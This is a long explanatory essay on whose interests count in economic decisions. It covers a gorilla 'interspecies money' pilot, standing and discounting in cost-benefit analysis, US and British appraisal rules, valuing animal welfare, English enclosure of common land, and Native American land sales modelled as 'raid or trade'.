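Jonathan Ledgard, a former foreign correspondent for The Economist, wants animals to have their own money, an idea he calls interspecies money. According to Brookings' *Interspecies money is here*, his company, Tehanu, gave a family of mountain gorillas in Rwanda a digital identity and an account in August 2024. Tehanu acts as the gorillas' trustee. It uses artificial intelligence to help infer what they need, then pays people who live nearby to provide it, for instance by keeping poachers away or collecting data on the animals' health.

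In *Gorillas with Digital Wallets?* (2025), an Adastra podcast interview, Ledgard argues that animals could express their interests through money, as people do. But a person who buys bread decides what to give up for it and can refuse if the price is too high, while the gorillas don't know that their account exists. Tehanu chooses what to buy, and if it misreads their needs, they can't correct it or take their money elsewhere. The trustee therefore has the market voice, even though the gorillas' money can affect what people near the park do for a living.

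The Whanganui River's guardians also spend money for something that cannot instruct them, but they have a legal duty to it and face public audits. The Brookings article, whose authors co-chaired a working group on expanding interspecies money, acknowledges that the scheme still needs a way to choose trustees and ensure they act responsibly.

The scheme also needs donors. Tehanu valued Rwanda's gorillas at nearly $1.4 billion, about a tenth of the country's national product. Foreign tourists pay $1,500 each for a permit to visit them. Few people would pay to see an endangered beetle, so its account would depend on donations from governments or charities. The working group wanted to extend the scheme to 100 species by 2030, using money from charities, international institutions and rich governments. Tehanu's own plans include elephants in India and ancient beech trees in Romania.

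The Brookings article calls the pilot's early results encouraging but gives no figures on its effects. Rwanda's gorilla population was already growing by about 3 percent a year, with rangers and vets looking after it, so further growth would not show that the accounts had helped. Tehanu could test the accounts with a lottery like the one in Uganda. It could open accounts for some groups of animals and not others, give local people the same total amount in both places, and compare injuries, poaching and survival over several years. If the animals with accounts did no better, any benefit would have come from paying local people rather than from the accounts.

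## Whose welfare counts in cost-benefit analysis?

Before officials approve a dam or limit a pollutant, they often estimate the gains and losses in money and compare the totals. Gorillas, or people with no money, can count in these totals even if they never buy anything, but someone first has to decide whose gains and losses to include.

Suppose a filter for a power station near a border would cost $60 million. The cleaner air would be worth $40 million to people in the same country and $30 million to people across the border. The filter has a net cost of $20 million if officials count only residents, but a net benefit of $10 million if they also count the neighbours. Officials can't decide which total to use by measuring the smoke more accurately.

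The usual justification for cost-benefit analysis comes from the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks. In 1939 they proposed that a project is worthwhile if the people who gain could compensate the people who lose and still come out ahead. Nobody has to pay the compensation. A party without standing is in a worse position than other losers, who may also go uncompensated, because the analysis doesn't count its losses against the project.

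### Four forms of standing

Whittington and MacRae (1986), in *The issue of standing in cost-benefit analysis*, borrowed the word "standing" from the courts and distinguished four ways to have it:

1. A party can take part in the decision, as a resident does by speaking at a public hearing.
2. Analysts can count its preferences, usually by estimating its willingness to pay.
3. If it can't express preferences, they can count its welfare. A baby has no opinion about water pipes, but an analyst can estimate how many illnesses new ones would spare her.
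4. Others whom it did not choose can represent it, as guardians do for the Whanganui River.

People born in 2150 can't attend a hearing or be asked what they would pay for a cooler climate, so they, like animals, depend on the third and fourth forms. Foreigners have clear preferences but usually no part in the decision. Whittington and MacRae also listed illegal immigrants, fetuses and criminals as difficult cases. They thought that experts and politicians would have to settle such cases together and would sometimes fail, but that analysts should at least be open about whom they were counting. Many analysts still aren't, and *Standing in Cost-Benefit Analysis*, a later attempt at a general framework, found that most government agencies offer only vague or permissive guidance.

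### Foreigners, thieves and the law

Trumbull (1990), in *Who has standing in cost-benefit analysis?*, argued that analysts could resolve these cases using the value judgements that already underlie the method. Dobes, in *Defining Regional "Standing" for Cost–Benefit Analysis in Federated Countries*, says that this led Trumbull to ignore national borders, and that Whittington and MacRae replied that an analysis without borders would never end. Their reply is weaker than it seems, because an analyst can stop once the remaining effects are too small to change the result, and counting the people downwind of the power station only requires looking just across the border.

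Zerbe (1991), in *Does benefit cost analysis stand alone?*, treated standing as a question of legal rights. Dobes interprets this to mean that an analyst counts only people who can use the country's courts. Canadians who breathe the fumes of an American factory can't sue in American courts, so an American appraisal would leave out the harm to them.

The legal approach to standing handles theft well. Suppose a thief would pay $500 for a bicycle that its owner would sell for $300. If both have standing, the theft creates a net gain of $200. Zerbe explains in *A Foundation for Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2023 draft) that the thief's gain doesn't count because the law against theft already expresses society's judgement about it. He makes an exception when the law itself is in question, so an analyst studying whether to legalise a drug has to count its users.

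Zerbe's approach of using law to decide whose welfare counts is much less convincing for parties that the law has left out. In a slave state, it would have excluded enslaved people from an appraisal of slavery's effects. Zerbe relies on law only where it is legitimate, as in a democracy, but even there unborn people can't vote or sue.

He includes outsiders by treating moral concern as a good that people will pay for. If Americans would pay $10 million to spare Canadians the fumes, that sum belongs in the American appraisal. The Americans thus act as proxies for the Canadians, whose health counts only as much as Americans care about it.

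Zerbe discusses a case where such concern is missing. Wealthy people in the Dominican Republic live in gated communities with good water, schools and police, while most of the country has poor services. In his example, the rich won't pay for better ones and the poor can't offer enough to cover the cost, so the services would fail an ordinary appraisal. But if the poor have a right to them, the analyst should use willingness to accept, the least that people would take to give something up. That could be far more than they could offer to pay, because income doesn't limit it. The hungry man at the bread auction, who could offer only three coins for a loaf, might have refused a hundred for it if he had owned it.

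### A million dollars in a hundred years

Future people usually have some standing in official appraisals, since analysts include effects that will happen decades from now. Discounting reduces how much those effects count. A loss of $1,000,000 in 100 years is worth about $138,000 today at a discount rate of 2 percent, $52,000 at 3 percent and $1,150 at 7 percent. A government that used 7 percent would refuse to spend $2,000 now to prevent that loss.

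Economists often justify a rate with a formula named after Frank Ramsey, a British philosopher and mathematician who studied how much a nation should save:

r = δ + η × g.

Here r is the discount rate for money, and δ is the rate at which the government discounts welfare itself. A positive δ means that the same pain counts for less if it happens later. Ramsey thought this indefensible. Some economists still include a small allowance in δ for the chance that a catastrophe will leave nobody to benefit. Farhi and Werning argue for counting children directly, as well as through their parents' love, which supports a lower δ.

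The other two symbols deal with wealth. The growth rate of consumption per person is g, and η measures how quickly an extra dollar becomes less useful as people get richer. If η is 1, a dollar does half as much good for somebody who is twice as rich. If η is 2, it does a quarter as much. Well-known choices give very different results:

| Assumptions | δ | η | g | Discount rate | Value today of losing $1,000,000 in 100 years |
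|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nicholas Stern's 2006 climate review | 0.1% | 1 | 1.3% | 1.4% | $249,000 |
| William Nordhaus, replying to Stern | 1.5% | 2 | 2% | 5.5% | $4,700 |
| A shrinking economy | 0% | 1 | −1% | −1% | $2,730,000 |

In the last row, later people are poorer, so a dollar lost then does more harm than a dollar lost now. A mine owner who expected poorer buyers would nevertheless leave them less. This is the best argument for letting an official appraisal correct the market, but it works only if officials are willing to forecast decline. If they assume steady growth, the formula makes future losses look small even when those losses would stop the growth.

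Other economists base the discount rate on what money could earn elsewhere. Zerbe describes a project that costs 100 coins now and returns 200 in thirty years. At 2 percent, the return is worth about 110 coins today, so the project passes the cost-benefit test. But if the 100 coins could have earned 7 percent in private business, they would have grown to 761 in the same period. This difference is a good reason not to spend capital on weak projects, though future people gain only if somebody saves the money for them.

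Zerbe favours using both rates. A project has to repay its cost with interest at 7 percent, and the analyst discounts whatever is left over at 2 percent. A project that costs 100 coins and returns 50 a year for six years is worth about 172 coins by this method, compared with 138 at 7 percent throughout and 180 at 2 percent. Zerbe also rejects the Ramsey formula as circular because its derivation assumes a discount rate. The formula does need δ, the discount rate on welfare, as an input, and the mathematics doesn't supply it. But r is the discount rate on money, so a government that has chosen δ on ethical grounds can still use the formula to work out r.

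Uncertainty about the discount rate is a reason to use lower rates for the distant future. If the right rate is equally likely to be 1 percent or 7 percent, a loss of $1,000,000 in a century is worth either about $370,000 or about $1,150 today, and the average is about $185,000. A single rate of about 1.7 percent gives the same result, which is well below the 4 percent midpoint of the two rates. This single rate gets closer to 1 percent as the loss moves further into the future.

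### Circular A-4

American agencies appraise regulations using Circular A-4, a guide that the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued in 2003. It required agencies to show results at discount rates of both 7 percent, an estimate of the return on private capital, and 3 percent, for effects on what people consume. They could add a lower rate for effects on later generations.

In November 2023 OMB replaced both rates with a default discount rate of 2 percent, as the Sabin Center's *Office of Management and Budget (OMB) Revisions to Circular A-4* explains. The default fell in steps for the distant future, reaching 1.1 percent by the 2160s. OMB also set out when agencies could count effects outside the United States.

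The new version also helped people with little money. *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* notes that OMB kept its advice on distributional weights, which make a dollar count for more when it goes to a poorer person. With OMB's suggested η of 1.4, a person with half the typical income gets a weight of about 2.6, and a person with twice the typical income gets about 0.4. If the two bidders for bread had those incomes, his three coins would count as 7.9 and her five as 1.9. Even without such weights, agencies have generally valued a given reduction in the risk of death equally, whatever the person's income.

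*What OIRA Peer Reviewers Advised Regarding Notable Proposed Updates to Circular A-4*, by an economist whom OMB asked to review the draft revision, reports that most reviewers thought the changes on discounting, distribution and scope were ill-advised. Another reviewer, Cordes (2026), supported a revision, with some caveats, in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*.

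OMB's 2023 circular lasted little more than a year. On January 31, 2025, President Trump signed *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025), an executive order that required OMB to revoke it and reinstate the 2003 version. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) then changed the discount rates its staff use, according to EDGI's *Changes to EPA’s COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy*. OMB published new discount rates in March 2026, but they are for other purposes, such as deciding whether to lease or buy a building, and do not apply to regulatory analysis (OMB, 2026). Under the 2023 circular, a loss of $1,000,000 a century from now was worth more than $138,000 today, because the rate fell below 2 percent for the distant future. At the restored circular's two main rates, the same loss is worth $52,000 or $1,150.

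### Climate damage at home and abroad

American agencies have estimated the social cost of carbon since 2008, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2025). The social cost of carbon is the damage that one more ton of carbon dioxide will do, added up over the years it affects the climate and discounted to the present. Foreigners and future people suffer most of this damage, so the estimate depends heavily on whether their welfare counts.

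Legal Planet's *Whose Interests Count?* explains that the first Trump administration's estimate of the social cost of carbon was about a tenth of the Obama administration's, mainly because it counted only damage inside the United States. It also used a higher discount rate. Under President Biden, the EPA counted damage worldwide, discounted it at about 2 percent and arrived at $190 a ton.

Defenders of a domestic count can say that a government answers to its own citizens, and American appraisals of other regulations have mostly focused on effects at home. But if every government counted only domestic effects, all of them could end up worse off. Suppose each of ten countries can avoid emitting a ton for $30, and each ton does $10 of damage in every country. If each country counts only its own $10, none acts, and each suffers $100 of damage from the ten tons. If they all acted, each would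 pay $30 and avoid the $100. Legal Planet also points out that a consistent domestic count would have to leave out regulatory costs that foreign investors and customers bear, and include the harm that damage abroad does to Americans.

The second Trump administration went further than counting only domestic damage. In May 2025 Jeffrey Clark, the acting head of regulatory review, told agencies to stop putting a price on climate damage unless a law plainly required it (Chemnick 2025, *White House bars agencies from using social cost of carbon*). Clark expected such cases to be "few to none", according to Argus Media, and told agencies to consider only domestic effects even then. He argued that the estimates were too uncertain to use. They are very uncertain, but leaving the damage out of the total has the same effect as valuing it at zero, which few people who study climate change would defend.

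American law does little to help future people here. The National Environmental Policy Act describes each generation as "trustee of the environment for succeeding generations", much as Pigou described the state, but Legal Planet notes that the Supreme Court has held the provision unenforceable.

Some of the people the EPA later left out of its totals are living Americans. *EPA Will No Longer Consider Lives Saved in Pollution Rules, Only Cost* (Zhang, January 2026) reported that the agency would stop counting the lives its air pollution rules save. The EPA said it would still consider health effects, but without putting a price on them. In February 2026 it repealed its finding that greenhouse gases endanger the public, along with its greenhouse gas standards for vehicles, and officials announced savings of $1.3 trillion. *EPA’s Misleading Claim of $1.3 Trillion in Deregulatory ‘Savings’* (McDonald,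 2026) found that this figure left out all the benefits of the standards, and that by one of the EPA's own calculations the repeal could cost the country billions.

The EPA repealed its standards for power plants in September 2026. In November, Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* estimated that these repeals, together with a proposed weakening of other vehicle standards, would cause 95,000 premature deaths between 2032 and 2050. For power plants, the lost health benefits alone were more than double the EPA's estimate of the savings, even without counting foreigners or any damage from climate change. Hankins, Doniger and Levin's *The EPA Cooks the Books in Trying to Cook the Planet* (2026) describes the lawsuits that NRDC and other environmental groups have filed over the repeals.

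### The British approach

The British Treasury's guide, the Green Book, has changed less from one government to the next. Its 2022 edition uses the Ramsey formula to set a discount rate of 3.5 percent. Growth of 2 percent and an η of 1 account for 2 points, pure impatience for half a point, and the risk of catastrophe and similar shocks for the last point. The rate falls to 3 percent after 30 years and 2.5 percent after 75, so a loss of £1,000,000 in a century is worth about £51,000 today. That is close to the American figure at 3 percent and far above the one at 7 percent.

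Britain also avoids deciding whose climate damage to count. Since 2021 its officials have valued a ton of carbon dioxide at roughly £250, based on the cost of meeting the country's climate targets. Foreigners and future people benefit from this to the extent that Parliament considered them when it set the targets. The Green Book has been less explicit about standing in general, and Dobes lists the 2003 edition among the texts that hardly discuss it.

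### What a hen's comfort is worth

The more common of two ways to include animals in an appraisal is to estimate what people would pay for the animals to live better, as Norwood and Lusk did in their egg auctions. This method misses any benefit to animals that nobody wants to buy. American officials distribute rabies vaccine to wild foxes and raccoons to protect people, pets and livestock. The vaccine also spares the wild animals a terrible disease, but economic studies of the programme give that no value. People can also be wrong about what animals need. Shoppers often pay extra for products from small family farms, where animals are not always better off.

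The other way is to count the animals' own welfare. Mark Budolfson, Romain Espinosa, Bob Fischer and Nicolas Treich have proposed a method for this. Health economists already use the quality-adjusted life year, or QALY, which is a year lived in full health. If people would give up three months of life to avoid spending a year with a broken leg, that year counts as 0.75 QALYs. Animals can't tell us what they would trade, so the method scores their lives from signs such as hunger, fear, injury and the freedom to behave normally. A life full of suffering can score below zero.

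The next step is to put animals and people on one scale, using an estimate of how good or bad a life a species can have compared with a human's. The simplest version compares brain cells. A chicken has about 61 million neurons in its forebrain and a human about 21 billion, which gives a ratio of 0.0029. If a larger cage improves a hen's year by 0.25 on the animal scale, and a human QALY is worth $580,000, the improvement is worth

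0.25 × 0.0029 × $580,000 ≈ $420.

By comparison, the average bidder in the egg auctions would have paid about $24 a year per hen, assuming each hen lays 25 dozen eggs a year. That was for a bigger change, from a cage to an aviary with pasture. Better housing that costs $10 per hen a year would pass either test. But the gap matters for more expensive reforms, and many actual shoppers would pay nothing.

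The neuron ratio is the weakest number in the calculation. Mental abilities don't rise in proportion to brain cells, and nobody knows how closely either matches the capacity to suffer. Fischer has combined many traits, such as learning and responses to pain, but researchers then have to decide how much each trait should count, and they have little evidence for many species. Surveys could ask people how many years as a pig they would trade for one as a human, but respondents have no experience of being a pig. Still, an estimate can be wrong without changing a decision. If the larger cage cost $10 a hen, it would be worth the money unless the $420 estimate was more than 42 times too high.

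The method gives hens standing, but it values their welfare using the $580,000 figure, which reflects what people will pay to protect their own health. In a country where that figure was a tenth as high, the same relief for the same hen would be worth $42. Reforms can also change how many animals farmers raise, and cost-benefit analysis has no accepted way to value lives that would not otherwise begin.

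Voters may object if hens' welfare outweighs people's. Budolfson and his colleagues suggest a government could multiply animals' welfare by a further fraction to reflect how much its citizens care about the species. They accept that this would be a political compromise with no basis in the animals' welfare, and they compare it to discounting future people's welfare merely to make a climate policy acceptable.

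They also use the method to judge an imaginary medical experiment. It would harm 20 chimpanzees, each losing 8 years on the animal scale, and a chimpanzee's year counts as 0.85 of a human's. The total loss is 20 × 8 × 0.85 = 136 QALYs. The experiment has a 10 percent chance of producing a drug that would cure a third of the patients who take it and give each of those cured 3 QALYs. If X patients take it every year, the expected gain is 0.1X QALYs a year, or 2X in present value at a discount rate of 5 percent. The experiment is justified if more than 68 patients a year would take the drug. At 2 percent, 28 patients would be enough. A lower discount rate gives more weight to future patients, which here makes it easier to justify harming animals now.

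The law article *Animals in Cost-Benefit Analysis* argues that existing law usually allows American agencies to value animals' welfare, and often requires them to when a policy would substantially affect animals. According to Sentient Media, the economists Jim Leitzel and Sabina Shaikh suspect that current conditions on American farms would fail a cost-benefit test that included the animals, because there are so many of them. They have not done the calculation. Even if an agency did it and the result was poor, that would not by itself require anyone to change how farmers keep hens.

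## Did enclosure of common land create a propertyless workforce?

A reform can pass a cost-benefit test even if nobody compensates the people who lose from it. The enclosure of England's common land may have been one such reform. Parliament passed 5,383 acts, most of them between 1750 and 1830, that divided shared fields and pastures into private farms. Supporters expected better harvests, but critics thought the acts deprived poor families of the land they lived on and left them with nothing to sell except their labour.

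### Common rights

In an unenclosed village, farmers held long strips of land scattered across two or three large open fields. Each strip had its own farmer while crops were growing, but after the harvest everyone with grazing rights could put animals on the stubble. The village also had commons, which included meadows, woods and rough land known as waste. A common right allowed a person to use such land in a particular way, such as grazing a cow, cutting turf or furze for fuel, or digging clay for building. Some commons survive, including Port Meadow in Oxford, where the city's freemen have grazed animals since Saxon times, according to the University of Oxford's *Enclosing the English Commons*.

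Poor families also gleaned, picking up the grain that the reapers had left behind. Women and children did most of this work, and a family could gather enough for weeks of bread. In 1788 the Court of Common Pleas ruled that nobody had a general legal right to glean, but the custom continued in many villages.

Grazing rights were the most valuable common rights, and they usually belonged to whoever owned land or certain cottages in the village. A labourer could use them by renting one of those cottages. Other people kept a few geese or collected firewood on the waste without any right to do so, because nobody had ever stopped them.

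### How an enclosure act worked

Before the eighteenth century, landowners could normally enclose a whole parish only if they all agreed. *The Economic Effects of the English Parliamentary Enclosures* (Heldring, Robinson and Vollmer, 2024) describes how Parliament let landowners overrule those who refused. Those in favour hired a lawyer to draft a bill, posted a notice on the church door for three Sundays in summer, and sent Parliament a list of owners showing who supported the bill. Parliament usually expected the support of people who owned at least three quarters of the land by value. A few large owners could therefore outvote dozens of small ones, and labourers without land had no vote.

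If the bill passed, commissioners went to the parish, mapped it and heard claims. They then abolished the common rights and gave each successful claimant a compact plot. In Kingston Deverill, Wiltshire, the process lasted from June 1782 to August 1785.

Enclosure commissioners compensated people who could prove a legal right. If a cottage had grazing rights, its owner received land as compensation, and a labourer who rented the cottage lost his grazing. People who had used the uncultivated common land only by custom often received nothing.

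Even villagers who received a plot could still lose it, because each owner had to pay a share of the cost of lawyers, surveyors, roads and fences. One estimate puts the average cost at £12 an acre or more. At that rate, a farmer with 20 acres would have owed £240, nearly five times his annual earnings in the late eighteenth century. Some small owners had to sell. In Barton-upon-Humber in Lincolnshire, three families owned 63 percent of the parish after enclosure.

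In *The Enclosure of Open Fields*, McCloskey (1972) put the area enclosed by act of Parliament at about 6 million acres, nearly a fifth of England. She guessed that landowners had enclosed another 8 million by agreement. Much of the country was therefore private farmland long before Parliament became involved. According to an essay from the Hoover Institution, a little over a third of parishes still had open fields and commons in 1750.

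### Theft by law

Karl Marx used enclosure to explain where capitalism's first workers came from. People who can feed themselves from their own land have little reason to work in somebody else's factory. In *Capital* (1867), he argued that landlords had driven English peasants off the land, beginning in the late fifteenth century. He called this process primitive accumulation because it concentrated property in a few hands and left everyone else dependent on wages. He wrote that by the eighteenth century the law itself had become the instrument of theft.

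Cohen and Weitzman (1975) point out that Marx saw enclosure both as progress towards a more productive economy and as a disaster for the people who lived through it. He did not think the old system should have lasted.

The best-known account of enclosure as a disaster is J. L. and Barbara Hammond's *The Village Labourer* (1911), which describes large landowners using Parliament to dispossess small farmers and cottagers. E. P. Thompson agreed in 1963, calling enclosure "a plain enough case of class robbery".

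Later historians found little corruption. Most commissioners seem to have followed the rules carefully, so "robbery" is misleading if it means that they broke the law. But the rules favoured people with documents, and many commoners had no title that a court would have defended, so even an honest commissioner could leave them with nothing.

### Chambers's reply

In *Enclosure and Labour Supply in the Industrial Revolution*, the historian J. D. Chambers (1953) found that villages generally kept or gained people after an enclosure act. Workers were needed to plant hedges, dig ditches and build new roads, and crops such as turnips took more work than the old fallow fields. He thought the factories got their workers from population growth. England's population more than doubled between 1750 and 1830, and villages could not employ all the children who grew up in them.

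Snell (2012) calls Chambers's arguments "a virtual orthodoxy" and notes that other historians often repeated them in stronger terms than Chambers had. Chambers himself accepted that the commons had given labourers some protection against complete dependence on wages, and that enclosure took that protection away.

Chambers's population figures can't show whether people left. Suppose a parish has 400 inhabitants, and over the next few decades births exceed deaths by 160. If a census then counts 480 people, the parish has grown by a fifth, but 80 more people have moved out than moved in. *Parliamentary Enclosure and Uprooted Labor* describes later research that found his evidence inadequate for this kind of reason. In 1978 Nicholas Crafts compared counties and found that people were slightly more likely to leave counties with more parliamentary enclosure.

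A growing village can also have less regular work. Snell's research, based on records of people who might need poor relief, found that employment became more seasonal after enclosure. A man with work at harvest but none in January would have felt the loss of his cow most in winter.

### Who had a cow?

Common rights were valuable to those who had them. In 1990 the economic historian Jane Humphries calculated that the milk from one cow could be worth about half a farm labourer's yearly wage. Women and children did much of the work of tending animals and gathering fuel, so when a family lost its rights, it depended more on the father's pay. It also lost food it had obtained without money, which was part of what Sen would call its entitlement.

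In a 1993 book about Northamptonshire, J. M. Neeson used tax returns, manor records and enclosure awards to find out who had held common rights. She concluded that England still had a peasantry in the eighteenth century, made up of smallholders, cottagers and some people with no land. Common rights allowed them to refuse some of the work that farmers offered, and supporters of enclosure at the time complained about this independence. Neeson argued that Parliament's enclosure acts destroyed that independence.

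Leigh Shaw-Taylor examined ten settlements in the south and east Midlands in *Parliamentary Enclosure and the Emergence of an English Agricultural Proletariat* (2001) and found that most labourers had no grazing rights before enclosure. Losing the commons cannot have made these labourers dependent on wages, because they already depended on them.

His finding is the best evidence against the Hammonds' version, but his ten settlements may not represent places with large areas of waste, where it was easier to keep an animal without a formal right. The study also concerns pasture, and a labourer with no cow could still lose his source of fuel when someone fenced off the heath.

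Neeson and Shaw-Taylor may also disagree less than they seem to. Her commoners included small farmers and craftsmen as well as labourers, and the farmers and craftsmen could lose a lot even if most labourers had nothing to lose. Compensation didn't always protect them. Tan's *'The Bull is Half the Herd'* argues that open fields made it cheaper to keep cows. Villagers who grazed their animals together could share a bull and a herdsman, but a cottager with a small fenced plot had to make his own arrangements. He might have been better off keeping the grazing right than getting land for it.

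The labourers in Shaw-Taylor's villages may have come from families that lost their land much earlier. Cohen and Weitzman think the decisive changes took place between about 1450 and 1750, and that many of Parliament's enclosure acts only confirmed them. Marx's account also begins in the fifteenth century, so evidence about the later acts tests only the last part of it. The acts made some families propertyless, but most of England's landless workforce probably existed already. To find out how much of it came from earlier enclosures, historians would need to trace families in parishes that enclosed early and in similar parishes that didn't.

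### Harvests and rents

Supporters of enclosure expected it to produce more food, and Arthur Young, who toured English farms and wrote about them, thought it raised wheat yields by half. In 1982, however, Robert Allen analysed 231 farms that Young had described between 1768 and 1770 and found no significant difference in productivity between open and enclosed land, though rents were higher on enclosed land. He concluded that enclosure had mainly moved income from farmers to landlords. In 1992 he reported that enclosed parishes grew only about 1.9 percent more wheat per acre.

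Heldring and colleagues think such comparisons understate the effect, because many parishes without an act had already enclosed much of their land privately and had little left to gain. To deal with this, the researchers used differences in how strictly Parliament treated petitions. A committee made up mostly of local MPs checked each bill, and some committees passed more bills than others. For each parish, the researchers calculated how often petitions from the 350 nearest other parishes had succeeded. Where neighbours' petitions usually succeeded, a parish was more likely to get an act of its own. They argue that this link had nothing to do with how good the parish's soil or farmers were.

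The researchers had harvest data from the 1830s for about 3,600 parishes, 1,163 of which had an enclosure act. They estimated that parliamentary enclosure raised wheat yields by 45 percent, with a margin of error from about 8 to 82 percent. That estimate applies to parishes where enclosure depended on their chances in Parliament. For parishes in general, the effect was roughly 10 percent. The researchers also found that enclosed parishes had more turnips, better crop rotation and better roads.

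Enclosure made the distribution of land more unequal. The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0 (everyone has the same amount) to 1 (one person has everything). For land value in these parishes it averaged 0.74, and enclosure raised it by 0.22. The figure covers only people who owned or rented land, so it does not show what happened to labourers who did neither.

Rents rose too. For plots of land that belonged to charities, Heldring and colleagues compared rents before and after enclosure and found an increase of about 25 percent. Economists can turn this into an estimate of productivity. If 30 percent of income goes to landowners and nothing else changes, a 25 percent rise in rent means that output has gone up by

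0.30 × 25 = 7.5 percent.

This calculation assumes wages stayed the same, which is part of what Marx and his critics disagree about. If wages fell, some of the extra rent came out of workers' pay.

Together, these studies make it likely that enclosure improved harvests, though probably by much less than 45 percent in most places. Allen's sample depended on which farmers Young happened to meet, some of them at the York races, so it is only weak evidence that harvests did not improve.

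### Where the migrants went

Marx also expected dispossessed villagers to end up in factories. Heldring and colleagues used the 1851 census, which recorded people's birthplaces, to find parishes that had sent an unusually large share of their migrants to Lancashire, Cheshire and the West Riding of Yorkshire, the centre of English industry. About 5 percent of parishes had done so, and enclosure by Parliament raised a parish's chance of being among them by 3 percentage points.

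Most migrants didn't go far, however, and enclosure by act was common in the Midlands and the north, close to the factories. Migrants from enclosed parishes were no more likely than others to work in manufacturing. The census is therefore only weak evidence for Marx's account. An earlier draft, *The economic effects of the English Parliamentary enclosures* (2021), also found that enclosed parishes had fewer people for their area, which fits Marx's account better than Chambers's.

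People may also have left because town jobs looked attractive. Jane Takes On History's *Where Did the Workers Come From?* (2020) suggests that rural workers moved only once there were plenty of such jobs. The census doesn't show who was drawn by these jobs and who had lost a living on the land.

### Higher output, lower wages

Enclosure can increase output and still make workers poorer. The economist Martin Weitzman proved this in 1974, and Quaas and Stoeven (2013) note that Paul Samuelson reached a similar result the same year.

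Suppose 100 workers can either use a common or work for employers elsewhere. If n of them use the common, each produces 20 − 0.1n, because they get in one another's way. The others earn a wage of 8 + 0.1n, which is higher when fewer people are looking for jobs. With free access, workers move until both choices pay the same:

20 − 0.1n = 8 + 0.1n.

The solution is n = 60, and everybody earns 14. This wastes some labour. The last person to join the common takes home 14 but adds only about 8 to its total output, because the other users each get slightly less. If she took a job elsewhere, she would add about 14.

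Now one person becomes the owner of the common and hires workers at the going wage. He stops hiring when another worker would add less than she costs. The extra output from one more worker is 20 − 0.2n, so he hires until

20 − 0.2n = 8 + 0.1n,

which gives n = 40. The other 20 workers have to look for jobs elsewhere, and their competition pushes everyone's wage down to 12.

| | Free access | Profit-seeking owner |
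|---|---|---|
| Workers on the common | 60 | 40 |
| Income of each worker | 14 | 12 |
| Income of all workers | 1,400 | 1,200 |
| Rent from the common | 0 | 160 |
| Profit of employers elsewhere | 80 | 180 |
| Total output | 1,480 | 1,540 |

Output rises by 60, but workers lose 200. The owner of the common gains 160, and employers elsewhere gain 100 because labour is cheaper. These employers had no part in the enclosure and may not know it helped them.

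The winners gain enough to compensate the workers. If the owner paid 130 and the employers 80, each worker would receive 2.10 on top of the wage of 12, or 14.10 in total. The owner would still be ahead by 30 and the employers by 20. The rent from the common is not enough by itself, since even all of it would bring each worker to only 13.60. A village that kept ownership of its land and shared the rent equally would still need some of the employers' gain to make everybody better off.

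Cohen and Weitzman proved that workers lose in this way in general, as long as enclosure doesn't change how much a given number of people can produce on the land. If enclosure leads to better farming, the owner may want to hire more people. *Free Access versus Private Property in a Resource* (de Meza and Gould, 1987) identifies several cases in which everyone who loses free access ends up better off, even without compensation.

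In the example, the wage would return to 14 only if better farming raised the output of any given number of workers on the common by 75 percent. A 45 percent rise would bring it to only about 13.40. These numbers are invented, so they don't show what happened to English wages, but they show that a large improvement in farming may not be enough to protect workers.

Enclosure also costs money. If lawyers and fences cost 100 in the example, the owner still makes 60, but the economy is 40 worse off than it was with free access. *A Model of Enclosures* (Baker and Conning, 2026) shows how this waste can spread. Workers displaced from one common crowd onto another, which lowers what they can earn there and makes that common more profitable to enclose. If owners had to compensate the people they displaced, they would have less reason to follow other owners in enclosing. The owner in the example would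 not enclose if he had to pay the workers the full 200.

Weitzman's commons are open to everybody, but English villages usually restricted access to theirs. Suppose the village in the example already allows only 40 people to use the common. Output is then 1,540 even without enclosure. The 40 commoners earn 16 each, and the 60 outsiders earn 12. If a landlord encloses this common, output stays the same, but each commoner's income falls from 16 to 12, and the landlord collects the 160 they lose in total as rent. The outsiders lose nothing because, like most of the labourers in Shaw-Taylor's villages, they had no common rights.

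## When have owners lost property they could not defend?

Owners lose their market voice when somebody stronger can take their property or dictate its price. Unlike a labourer with no common rights, who had nothing for an enclosing landlord to take, Native American nations had land that settlers wanted. In 1790 they held most of what later became the United States.

### Raid or trade

In *Raid or Trade?*, Anderson and McChesney (1994) asked why settlers bought Native American land in some periods and fought for it in others. In their model, each side compares the deal on offer with what it would expect to gain or lose by fighting.

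Suppose some land is worth V = 100 coins to a settler, fighting would cost him C = 30, and p is his chance of winning. A fight is worth pV − C to him, so the most he will pay for a peaceful sale is

V − (pV − C) = (1 − p)V + C.

He will pay up to 80 coins for the land if he would win half the time, but at most 35 for the same land if he would win 95 percent of the time.

The owners make a similar calculation. Suppose the land is also worth 100 coins to them, fighting would cost them 30, and they think they have a 45 percent chance of winning. A fight is then worth 15 coins to them, so they will accept any price above that, although without the threat they would not have sold for less than 100. If the settler puts his own chance at 95 percent, the two sides can't both be right, but they can still agree on a price between 15 and 35 coins because fighting is expensive for both.

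Now suppose the government sends soldiers at the taxpayers' expense, and the settler's own cost of fighting falls to 5 coins. He will pay no more than 10 coins and the owners still want at least 15, so they fight.

The difficulty of negotiating also matters. According to The American Conservative's *Raiding and Trading in the American West*, the model predicts more trade where a tribe's rights to land are clear and its neighbours recognise them. Farming nations in the east met these conditions more often than peoples who followed the bison across the Plains.

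### Treaties and battles

Anderson and McChesney tested the model by counting treaties and battles. Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio* quotes a newspaper summary of their results, which says that treaties far outnumbered battles in every decade from 1790 to 1840. Over the next three decades, battles outnumbered treaties, and the number of battles soared after the army expanded during the Civil War. Anderson and McChesney attribute much of the change to the standing army. Settlers who had once fought for themselves or relied on a local militia could now ask the federal government to fight for them, and professional soldiers could advance their careers through war.

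The early record fits the model well. In *The Dark Side of Efficiency*, the legal scholar Eric Kades describes how dangerous wars with Native Americans were for colonists. In 1676, King Philip's War destroyed or damaged more than half the towns in Plymouth Colony and killed one in twelve of its men. George Washington advised Congress in 1783 that buying land would cost less than driving its owners out.

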